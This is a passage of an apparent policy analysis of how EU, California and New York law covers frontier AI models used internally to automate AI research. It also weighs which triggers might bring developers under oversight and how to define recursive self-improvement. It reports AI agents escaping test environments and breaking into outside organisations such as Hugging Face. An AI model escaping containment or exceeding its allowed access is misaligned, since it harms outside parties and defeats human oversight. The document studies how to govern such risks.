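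Biologists faced a more speculative danger in the early 1970s, when they learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss how to proceed safely.

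The NIH's June 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA research prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by risk. Riskier work needed a more secure laboratory, rated from P1 to P4, and often a weakened strain of bacteria unlikely to survive outside it. Institutions also had to set up committees to review the work. When years passed without the feared accidents, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little or no advance review.

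The system is still graded. Some experiments are exempt, others need only a notice to the institution's biosafety committee when they start, and riskier ones need the committee's approval first. A few also need approval from the NIH. The committee must have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Most of its members may still be colleagues of the scientist whose experiment they review, so the oversight is inexpensive but not very independent.

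The bigger gap is that the guidelines bind only institutions that receive NIH support for this kind of research, and the main penalty is losing that support. A company that pays for its own work can ignore them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap locally in 1977 with a law that also covered private laboratories. The city later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the rules did not drive the research away, though they may have had little to do with the city's success.

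The same gap has affected policy on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and announced a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 an executive order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to replace the 2024 policy and propose ways to control research that receives no federal money. These changes show how hard it is to define the dangerous part of a field when an experiment that may help scientists prepare for a pandemic may also cause one.

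US law requires a laboratory to register before it may possess any of the most dangerous known pathogens and toxins, called select agents, regardless of who funds the work. Staff need a security check, and government inspectors visit. The law excludes some weakened strains and small amounts of toxin, but it has no general exemption for research, because the danger arises in research.

### New chemicals

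US chemicals law has a research exemption, with conditions tied to the risk of exposure. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company normally has to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. It does not have to do so for small quantities made solely for research and development, provided that a technically qualified person supervises the work and the company warns the people who handle the chemical about any risk it has reason to suspect.

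The conditions are lighter if the chemical stays in laboratories that take precautions suited to a substance of unknown toxicity. The company then doesn't have to assess the risks first, because the precautions protect staff however toxic the chemical turns out to be. A "small" quantity means no more than the research reasonably needs. The company makes that judgement itself, and there is no fixed limit. The EPA may never learn that the chemical exists, although a company that finds evidence of a substantial risk has to report it.

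The EPA begins reviewing research on genetically engineered microbes when it leaves the laboratory. A company may do research in a suitable contained building without asking the agency. Before a field trial, it must apply and give the EPA 60 days to review the plan. The trial is still research and nothing is for sale, but the microbe could now spread.

| Field in the US | Research that needs no prior government review | Main condition | What ends the exemption |
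|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, under GLP | Exploratory studies | They are not the safety evidence for an application | Use as safety evidence |
| Recombinant DNA, under NIH guidelines | Most experiments | Low risk, or approval by a local committee | An experiment on the NIH's high-risk list |
| Select agents | Very little | A weakened strain or a small amount of toxin | Possession |
| New chemicals | Small quantities for research | Supervision and warnings to staff | Manufacture for ordinary commercial use |
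| Engineered microbes, under EPA rules | Work in a contained building | Containment | Release outdoors |

### When an exemption is cheap

A research exemption does little harm when somebody catches errors before they reach anyone who could be hurt, but it is dangerous when exposure can begin in the laboratory, before any later check. The timing of exposure explains most of the differences in the table better than the novelty of the science or the size of the industry does. Early drug research is full of mistakes, but companies have a financial reason to look for them and the law requires safety tests before a human trial. A single laboratory mistake with smallpox can start an outbreak before anyone catches it.

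A regulator who applies the principle still has to estimate how likely an accident is, and in 1976 the NIH's estimate for recombinant DNA was too high. The NIH could correct this quickly because it had written guidelines, which are easier to revise than a law. Containment can fail without anyone noticing, so an exemption that depends on containment also depends on how well it is checked.

In its review of other industries, Apollo Research focused on pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides because their harms, like those of AI, can spread fast and widely and be hard to reverse. This description fits some stages of AI research much better than others.

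### Which description fits AI research

Small experiments, such as the comparison of 40 small models, resemble drug discovery. A company that picks the wrong method wastes computing power and finds out when the larger model performs worse than expected. The error harms nobody outside the company, and a rule that made the company document every failed idea would add very little safety.

But AI research differs from a chemist's screening of compounds because the agent that runs a harmless experiment may itself be the most capable model the company has. An exemption based only on the small models under study would leave out the larger model running the experiment. The exemption should therefore depend on both, and an agent that could break out of its computing environment should require containment even when its assignment is trivial.

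During pretraining, a frontier model normally takes no actions in the world, so there is little chance of an accident like the one at Hugging Face. When pretraining ends, though, the company has weights that someone could steal and train further. The closest comparison is with biological select agents, where possession alone brings a duty to keep the material secure.

Exposure can begin once a model learns by acting, as it did at OpenAI, where agents misbehaved in both training and testing. For such research, the EPA's treatment of engineered microbes is a better guide than Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). It could proceed without permission inside effective containment, but would need permission once the agents could reach outside systems. OpenAI mistakenly believed its sandbox had no internet access, so a company's assurance that its containment works would not be enough.

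Internal deployment also weakens the later check. A flawed AI model may write the training data, run the tests and grade the answers for its successor, whereas an irreproducible cancer study doesn't help design the experiment that exposes it. The financial incentive to find errors is also less reliable. Bayer and Amgen looked for errors because any error could cost them money. An AI company has the same reason to find a method that doesn't work, but much less reason to find a flaw that leaves the model's scores unchanged or raises them.

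The comparison with pathogens can make AI sound more dangerous than the evidence supports. Scientists know what smallpox does to people, while the worst documented escape of AI agents caused limited financial damage and no injuries. The limited harm so far is a good reason to begin with containment and monitoring, which don't restrict the research itself, and to let an agency relax the rules if accidents don't happen. It is a weaker reason to delay regulation, because agents are becoming more capable and the next one to escape may be better at hacking.

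The NIH enforces its guidelines by threatening to withdraw research grants. This threat would have little effect on the leading AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers. An AI rule would instead need to be backed by a law that applies regardless of who funds the research, as the rules for select agents do.

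## Which internal models present laws already cover

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier AI, or soon will, regardless of who funds the research. The two state laws mention internal use directly but require little more than plans and reports. The AI Act imposes heavier duties, backed by the threat of large fines, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that never leaves the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the three laws as they stood in January and identifies ways for internal models to escape oversight under each.

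### What the AI Act applies to

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, so most of its duties depend on one of two events. "Placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, to a customer or for the developer's "own use in the Union". The developer can be based anywhere.

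The Act also separates models from systems. A model is essentially the trained weights, which do nothing until someone connects them to software. A system combines the model with that software, including an interface and perhaps tools such as a code editor. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to developers who place systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models, the article lists only placing on the market.

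Companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control, from the most capable general-purpose models. These duties are the most relevant to internal research, but they cover an internal model only if a model can legally count as placed on the market without being offered to anyone.

### Readings that bring internal models in

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, weighs the arguments for and against the Act covering internal models, and finds one argument for coverage more persuasive than the rest. To do useful research, a model needs access to code, computers and other tools, and once the developer has connected them, the model is part of a system. If the developer then lets its staff in the EU use the system, it has put the system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts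 that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models then apply, even if no customer has access to the model.

The argument is weakest where it relies on Recital 97. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and a court can use them to interpret an article but not to override it.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has published guidelines that offer a shorter route to covering internal models. Their examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include putting it in a public catalogue, copying it onto a customer's computers, and using it for internal processes. Pistillo thinks the Act's definitions can support the last example, since a company that uses a model in its own business is using it commercially. But this reading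 stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves very little difference between that and "putting into service", the Act's other event. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the law, and a court could disagree.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still apply to a weak, specialised system that a company uses in-house. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that result, though they may have wanted lighter duties for general-purpose models.

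Two further clauses could bring a company that uses AI for research within the Act, but with very few duties. Article 2(1)(b) covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU, for example when a system in California produces research that the company shares with its staff in Paris. Both clauses concern systems, and the Act's heaviest duties on systems are for uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring. AI research isn't on that list.

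### Readings that keep them out

The simplest objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and a court may assume lawmakers left it out on purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Under an exception in Recital 97, the duties for models don't apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as the work isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that designing its next model is purely internal work. The Commission could answer that the next model is a future product and that the old model's work is essential to it. That answer gets stronger as AI does more of the research. A company that uses a model to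 tidy up a few scripts could manage without it, but Anthropic would find that harder to argue, because AI already leads about a quarter of its research and development.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering everything before either step, including planning, pretraining and later training. On that reading, the exemption would end when staff start using the model for real work. But the recent break-ins by AI agents happened during tests, and MLex (2026) reported in September that the break-ins had led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the EU should update the Act to cover technology still in testing.

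The Commission holds that the duties on systemic risk run from the start of a model's main pretraining run until the company retires it, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). This seems to contradict the exemption unless the company eventually releases the model. Release brings the model into the Act, and the duties cover its whole life, so a company that plans a release has to comply from the beginning. GLP works in a similar way for a study that a drug company may later use in an application.

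If a company never releases a model, the Act covers it only if internal use counts. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than over the internal-only model that played the larger part in the Hugging Face break-in. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses the internal-only model to warn companies against assuming that the Act doesn't apply to what they keep in-house. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts had not yet agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model its developer is still testing.

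### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might claim this exemption for a model built to automate AI research, but the claim looks weak. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is not exempt once the model is in use. Kwon and Casper classify using AI to speed up commercial model development as product-oriented.

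The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year, and product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or improve its manufacture. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault in isolation, but not a model that works out how to get more computing from the company's chips.

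The analogy has limits. Size is a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. EU data-protection law also counts applied and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose can change too, because a basic discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. The word "sole" is probably more useful to a regulator than either test, because a frontier model that runs experiments and also helps the legal department has more than one purpose.

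### What the Code of Practice adds

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice setting out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must assess their models for this ability, which is also what makes internal use so valuable.

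Signatories must also prepare a Model Report when they place a model on the market. The report covers how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A regulator could learn a good deal about AI research automation from these reports.

For a model that never reaches the market, Kwon and Casper found that regulators mainly get reports of serious incidents and the company's Safety and Security Framework, a general description of its procedures. If Pistillo is right that internal use counts as placing on the market under Recital 97, the company must submit a full Model Report when that use begins.

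The Code also lets signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, gained the power to enforce the rules on them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

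So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In them, the Office asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations, had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

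The Commission evidently thinks that at least some of the Act's duties apply during tests. The clearest sign is an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident and that OpenAI failed to do so. If the research exemption covered all testing, OpenAI would not have had to report it. No court has yet ruled on the Commission's view.

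The Office's strongest powers are poorly suited to internal models. It can ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model, but that would not stop a company from using a model in California that it had never offered in the EU. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out what else they could require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem. That kind of order would work on an internal model too.

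### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less ambiguous. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish the usual transparency report on a model it keeps in-house. But separate clauses cover internal use by companies the law calls "large frontier developers."

Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

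Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report must note any connection with internal use. They must also give some employees a way to raise concerns anonymously and provide monthly updates on how they are addressing those concerns. These protections cover only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something odd may have no protection under this law.

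SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before a company's staff use it, and nobody outside the company has to approve that use. The summaries also depend on what the company chooses to assess. The law doesn't require monitoring during training and testing, though OpenAI has since asked California to add that requirement.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The start date announced at the time was 1 January 2027, so on that timetable the Act's duties had not yet begun in early December 2026.

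As amended, the Act also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use isn't deployment. But its separate clauses on internal use are nearly the same as SB 53's, including those on the published framework, the review before extensive internal use and the confidential quarterly summaries.

New York's RAISE Act and California's law differ in the details. New York will give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must also register with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so it has to work out which companies its law covers. But the RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who raise concerns.

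The Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A product available online will almost certainly have users in New York, but a company might be able to keep an internal model outside the Act by developing it elsewhere and not giving its New York offices access.

### The three gaps, eleven months later

Kwon and Casper call the first gap scope ambiguity. The main example in the state laws is the word "extensively", which neither law defines. It could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on the results. The ambiguity hardly matters any more for the main models at the largest companies. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code, which is extensive use by any sensible measure. The definition matters more for models like OpenAI's internal-only one, which few people used. A company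 could say it had not begun to use such a model extensively, even though a few users can do a lot of damage if each runs hundreds of agents.

The European Commission has taken a clearer position since Kwon and Casper wrote, but it hasn't ended the dispute. The rules have kept changing through the AI Omnibus, a package meant to simplify them (Slaughter and May, 2026), and lawmakers were still arguing about the research exemption in September. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

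The second gap comes from assessing a model at a single point in time. Companies usually keep each version of a product fixed for a while because customers depend on it, but they can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to need reporting. The state laws let each company decide what counts as a substantial change. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must update their Model Reports after a material change, such as giving the model more tools, but they too decide what is material.

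This gap has probably widened. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, the three months between summaries now contain as much progress as almost six months did before:

3 months × 1.9 = 5.7 months

A summary every three months can also come too late in a crisis. OpenAI's agents began misbehaving in May and broke into Hugging Face in July. A summary at the end of June would have come before the break-in, and the next would have come more than two months after it. The June summary might have warned the state, but only if someone at OpenAI had already understood what the agents were doing.

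The third gap is regulators' lack of information. They can learn about a released model from the journalists, researchers and customers who examine it, but they have no such sources for an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to show that a model comes under its authority, but needs that authority to demand the information. New York's register will help identify companies, but not the models they use internally. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check the summaries.

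The AI Office's new powers have narrowed this gap in Europe because it can now demand answers, but it still has to know what to ask. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents that the companies had already made public. Even access to a known model can be slow, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports. In November, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

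### Six months inside one company

Suppose a large AI company finishes training a model in California in December 2026. From January through June 2027, its staff and agents use the model to design a successor, which the company plans to sell. The company never offers the first model to anyone outside the company. Suppose also that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 as planned.

Under SB 53, the company must already have a published framework that covers internal use. It must review its risk assessments when it decides to use the model, because six months of designing a successor surely counts as extensive use. It then sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary for each of the two quarters. It doesn't have to publish anything about this model. If the agents break into another company's computers in April, the company using them may have to report the break-in within 15 days.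 But most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so a break-in that only exposed some data might not count.

Whether New York's law applies depends on where the company uses the model. If researchers in a Manhattan office run it, the model is arguably operating partly in the state. The company would then have to register and send New York its own set of summaries. If only the California offices have access, the company probably has no obligations to New York for this model, even if millions of New Yorkers later use its successor.

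Whether EU law applies also depends on where the model is used. If staff in Paris use it, Pistillo's argument applies and the company has placed the model on the market. The company must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also provide a Model Report if it has signed the Code. The company will probably reply that designing a successor is purely internal. The Commission can answer that the successor is the product and that the company relied on the model to build it. If nobody in the EU uses the model or its output, the Commission has very little basis for applying these rules.

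| | California | New York, if staff there use the model | EU, if staff there use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the model? | Yes | Probably | Probably, but lawyers disagree |
| Before internal use | Publish a framework and review the risk assessments | The same, and register | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories also write a Model Report |
| During the six months | Two confidential summaries | Two confidential summaries | Reassess after material changes |
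| After a reportable incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office |
| Is outside approval necessary? | No | No | No |

The Commission may still learn something about those six months through the successor. If the company plans to sell the successor in the EU and starts pretraining it in April, the Commission considers that the systemic-risk duties begin then. The company must assess the successor while the older model is helping to write the successor's training data and perhaps grading its tests. If a regulator asked how the company had carried out those assessments, the company would have to describe the older model's role.

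From January to March, the older model is designing its successor, but the legal duties that apply to the successor have not yet started. A company wanting to avoid both New York and EU rules during those months could limit model access to its California offices. Its only routine report to any of the three governments would then be a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services.

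## What should bring a developer or a model under oversight

All three laws start from the computing power used to train a model. A trigger is a test that brings a developer or a model inside the perimeter, and it could instead be based on the size of the company, what its models can do, or how much of its research AI carries out. Each option leaves out something different, and some leave out most of what happens when AI automates AI research.

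### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists the current thresholds. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

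Using training compute as the trigger for oversight has practical advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes compute as fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and notes that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. The company measures its own compute, but a regulator can track the scarce chips and electricity that large training runs need. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that compute also roughly predicted a model's capability in the years when bigger pretraining runs drove progress. Companies plan their compute before a run begins, so the trigger could apply before the model exists.

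The threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute has little science behind it. The Biden administration chose it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold was meant to cover only a handful of models, but by 2030 many of those above it would be well behind the frontier.

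Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let capable models slip underneath. The research organisation RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that sits exactly on California's line today would take, after two years:

10²⁶ × (½)³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

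The American laws would not cover that model, but the European one would. If AI-run research doubled the pace, so that the compute needed halved every four months, the same model would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and neither would cover it. So a company's compute becomes a poorer guide to its models as the company gets better at automating research.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how a developer could use a model above the compute threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then train a new model with that design using less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers could treat the new model as covered because a covered model helped invent it. But they would then have to decide how much help counts, what to do if people made half of the discovery, and whether the rule extends to whatever the new model invents.

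Training compute also doesn't measure how heavily a company uses a model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on many tasks when it had more time to work on an answer, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini's training compute almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations. A company could run hundreds of copies of such a model together for months without changing its training compute. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

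A company that wanted to stay under a compute threshold would have some choice in how it counts compute. It might leave out the compute another model used to write the training data, or the part of a run that failed and had to be restarted. Regulators can set rules for this, but the rules may differ between states. Regulators can also move the threshold, as the AI Act allows the European Commission to do. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer at the frontier, but it would not bring in a small model that is as dangerous as a large one.

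### The company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. When they wrote, they estimated that between five and ten American companies were at the frontier.

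They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. Drug regulators can deal with one product at a time, because development is slow and a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. In a bank, a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI companies face a similar risk, since one flawed model may help to train other models or monitor the company's security. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) fits their point about drugs, because its duties apply to a study of a particular product.

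The main advantage of this kind of law for internal research is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. A company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or using. The law would continuously cover a model that changes a little every day, like the one Kwon and Casper imagine. It would also cover risks that come from no single model, such as a poorly protected algorithmic discovery or an employee who sabotages a safety system.

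Accountants already measure spending, though a company would have to separate its AI research from its other costs. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Revenue is even simpler to measure than spending, but it is a poor test for this purpose. A company that kept its best model in-house and lived on investors' money might have no revenue, even though it could hardly avoid spending a billion dollars.

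A developer could try to avoid oversight by dividing the work among several firms that each stay below the limit. American law has dealt with this tactic before. Courts sometimes look through a company to the people behind it, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such scheme to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. An arrangement between independent partners would be harder to judge, for instance if a cloud provider paid for a developer's chips in return for shares.

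The more serious weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss small developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a firm that spends $50 million might pose a grave risk without coming near the threshold. How soon that happens depends partly on what drives Anthropic's acceleration, which METR and Tadepalli dispute. A spending test will still cover the companies that automate research if that work needs ever more chips, but it will miss more of them each year if most of the gains come from software alone.

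A company trigger can also work with different kinds of regulator. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which the US executive branch is considering. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Someone would still have to define which companies are frontier developers.

### Capability

It seems more sensible to regulate models because they are dangerous than because they were expensive. The leading companies already have thresholds of this kind for AI research in their voluntary frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have been a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

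Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest pace the company saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Automated research must plausibly account for much of this speedup, and the speedup must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

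Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

This threshold is much higher than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would have to become about ten times as fast before overall progress doubled. A company could therefore hand over much of its research to AI and still be below the threshold.

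Other companies have set different thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a lower one, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, and a higher one for full automation. One sign of reaching the higher threshold was making a full generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether the use of AI had made progress substantially faster than in the past, and whether a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. A company progressing at two and a half times its earlier rate would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's higher one.

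A developer can meet a threshold that one of its models does not. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had reported, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because one concerns the company's direction and the other a single model, but a law that used this threshold would have to choose which of the two to assess.

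Outside reviewers may conclude that a model crossed a threshold earlier than its developer says. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If legal duties had depended on Anthropic's own decision, they could have begun almost four months late.

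Better measurement may not settle such cases. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate is uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be above or below the threshold of 2. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said in February that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the previous version of its threshold had been reached, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

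The companies can also rewrite these frameworks. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could make the model safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, partly because it saw no sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. That fairly describes its position in the market, but it is also a good reason not to tie a legal trigger to the contents of a company's own policy. Anthropic's policy itself recommends that third parties ultimately decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough.

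A statutory threshold would still have problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, and Arnold and Llerena fear that reporting rules could do the same. The abilities are also most likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A regulator could require tests for these abilities, but it would then need another trigger to decide who must run them.

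### Activity

A law aimed at automated research could base oversight on how much of the research AI does. Clymer and colleagues propose counting AI agents as automating most of a company's research and engineering if going without them would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's engineers and researchers. No company would run that experiment, so they suggest watching other signs, such as how much code agents write, the length of the tasks they can complete, and what technical staff think of their help. Clymer and colleagues intended the definition to help researchers and policymakers discuss the risk, not to serve as a trigger for oversight.

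The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months. A law with a 10% threshold would have begun to apply during that time, possibly between two quarterly summaries. But the share depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. Thousands of small automated jobs could raise it if counted separately, and the company could lower it again by grouping them into one large category.

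The alternative is to look for missing human review. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has clarified what would count as meaningful approval. If one engineer approves 400 changes by AI agents in an eight-hour day, each change gets an average of 72 seconds, and a regulator would learn more from that figure than from the 400 approvals. Time spent per change and the share of changes that reviewers reject are both easy to log, but a company that knew the regulator was looking at these measures could improve them without improving the review.

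An activity trigger can cover even a small, cheap model that is never released, provided the company uses it for research. But it misses a great deal, including pretraining, when a company may have valuable weights to protect before any agent has used them. A law that applied only to automated research would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, the best-documented accident so far, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not doing AI research. A spending test would have covered it, because OpenAI spends far more than a billion dollars a year.

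### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Several proposals would go further and pause or ban RSI. The definition of RSI then matters much more, because nearly everything an AI company does with AI helps the next model a little. A model that tidies up chip-design code or filters junk out of web pages contributes to its successor, and arguably so does a spelling checker in the engineers' text editor. Few people would want a regulator to approve each use of the filter, though most would want some oversight of full RSI.

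Experts divide the space between these ends differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses the term RSI for full automation. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, uses "easy RSI" for something close to this, in which AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI. "Hard RSI" would be a system that rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The question is reasonable because at today's companies one model helps people train a different one, and a ban on hard RSI would not cover any of that work.

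The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, has started a project to find workable thresholds. It defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system improving its own design, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements. Under this definition, the compounding loop separates RSI from routine development. An agent that makes a training run 5% cheaper has done routine work if the gain ends there, but the same work counts as RSI if the cheaper run produces a better agent that finds the next saving.

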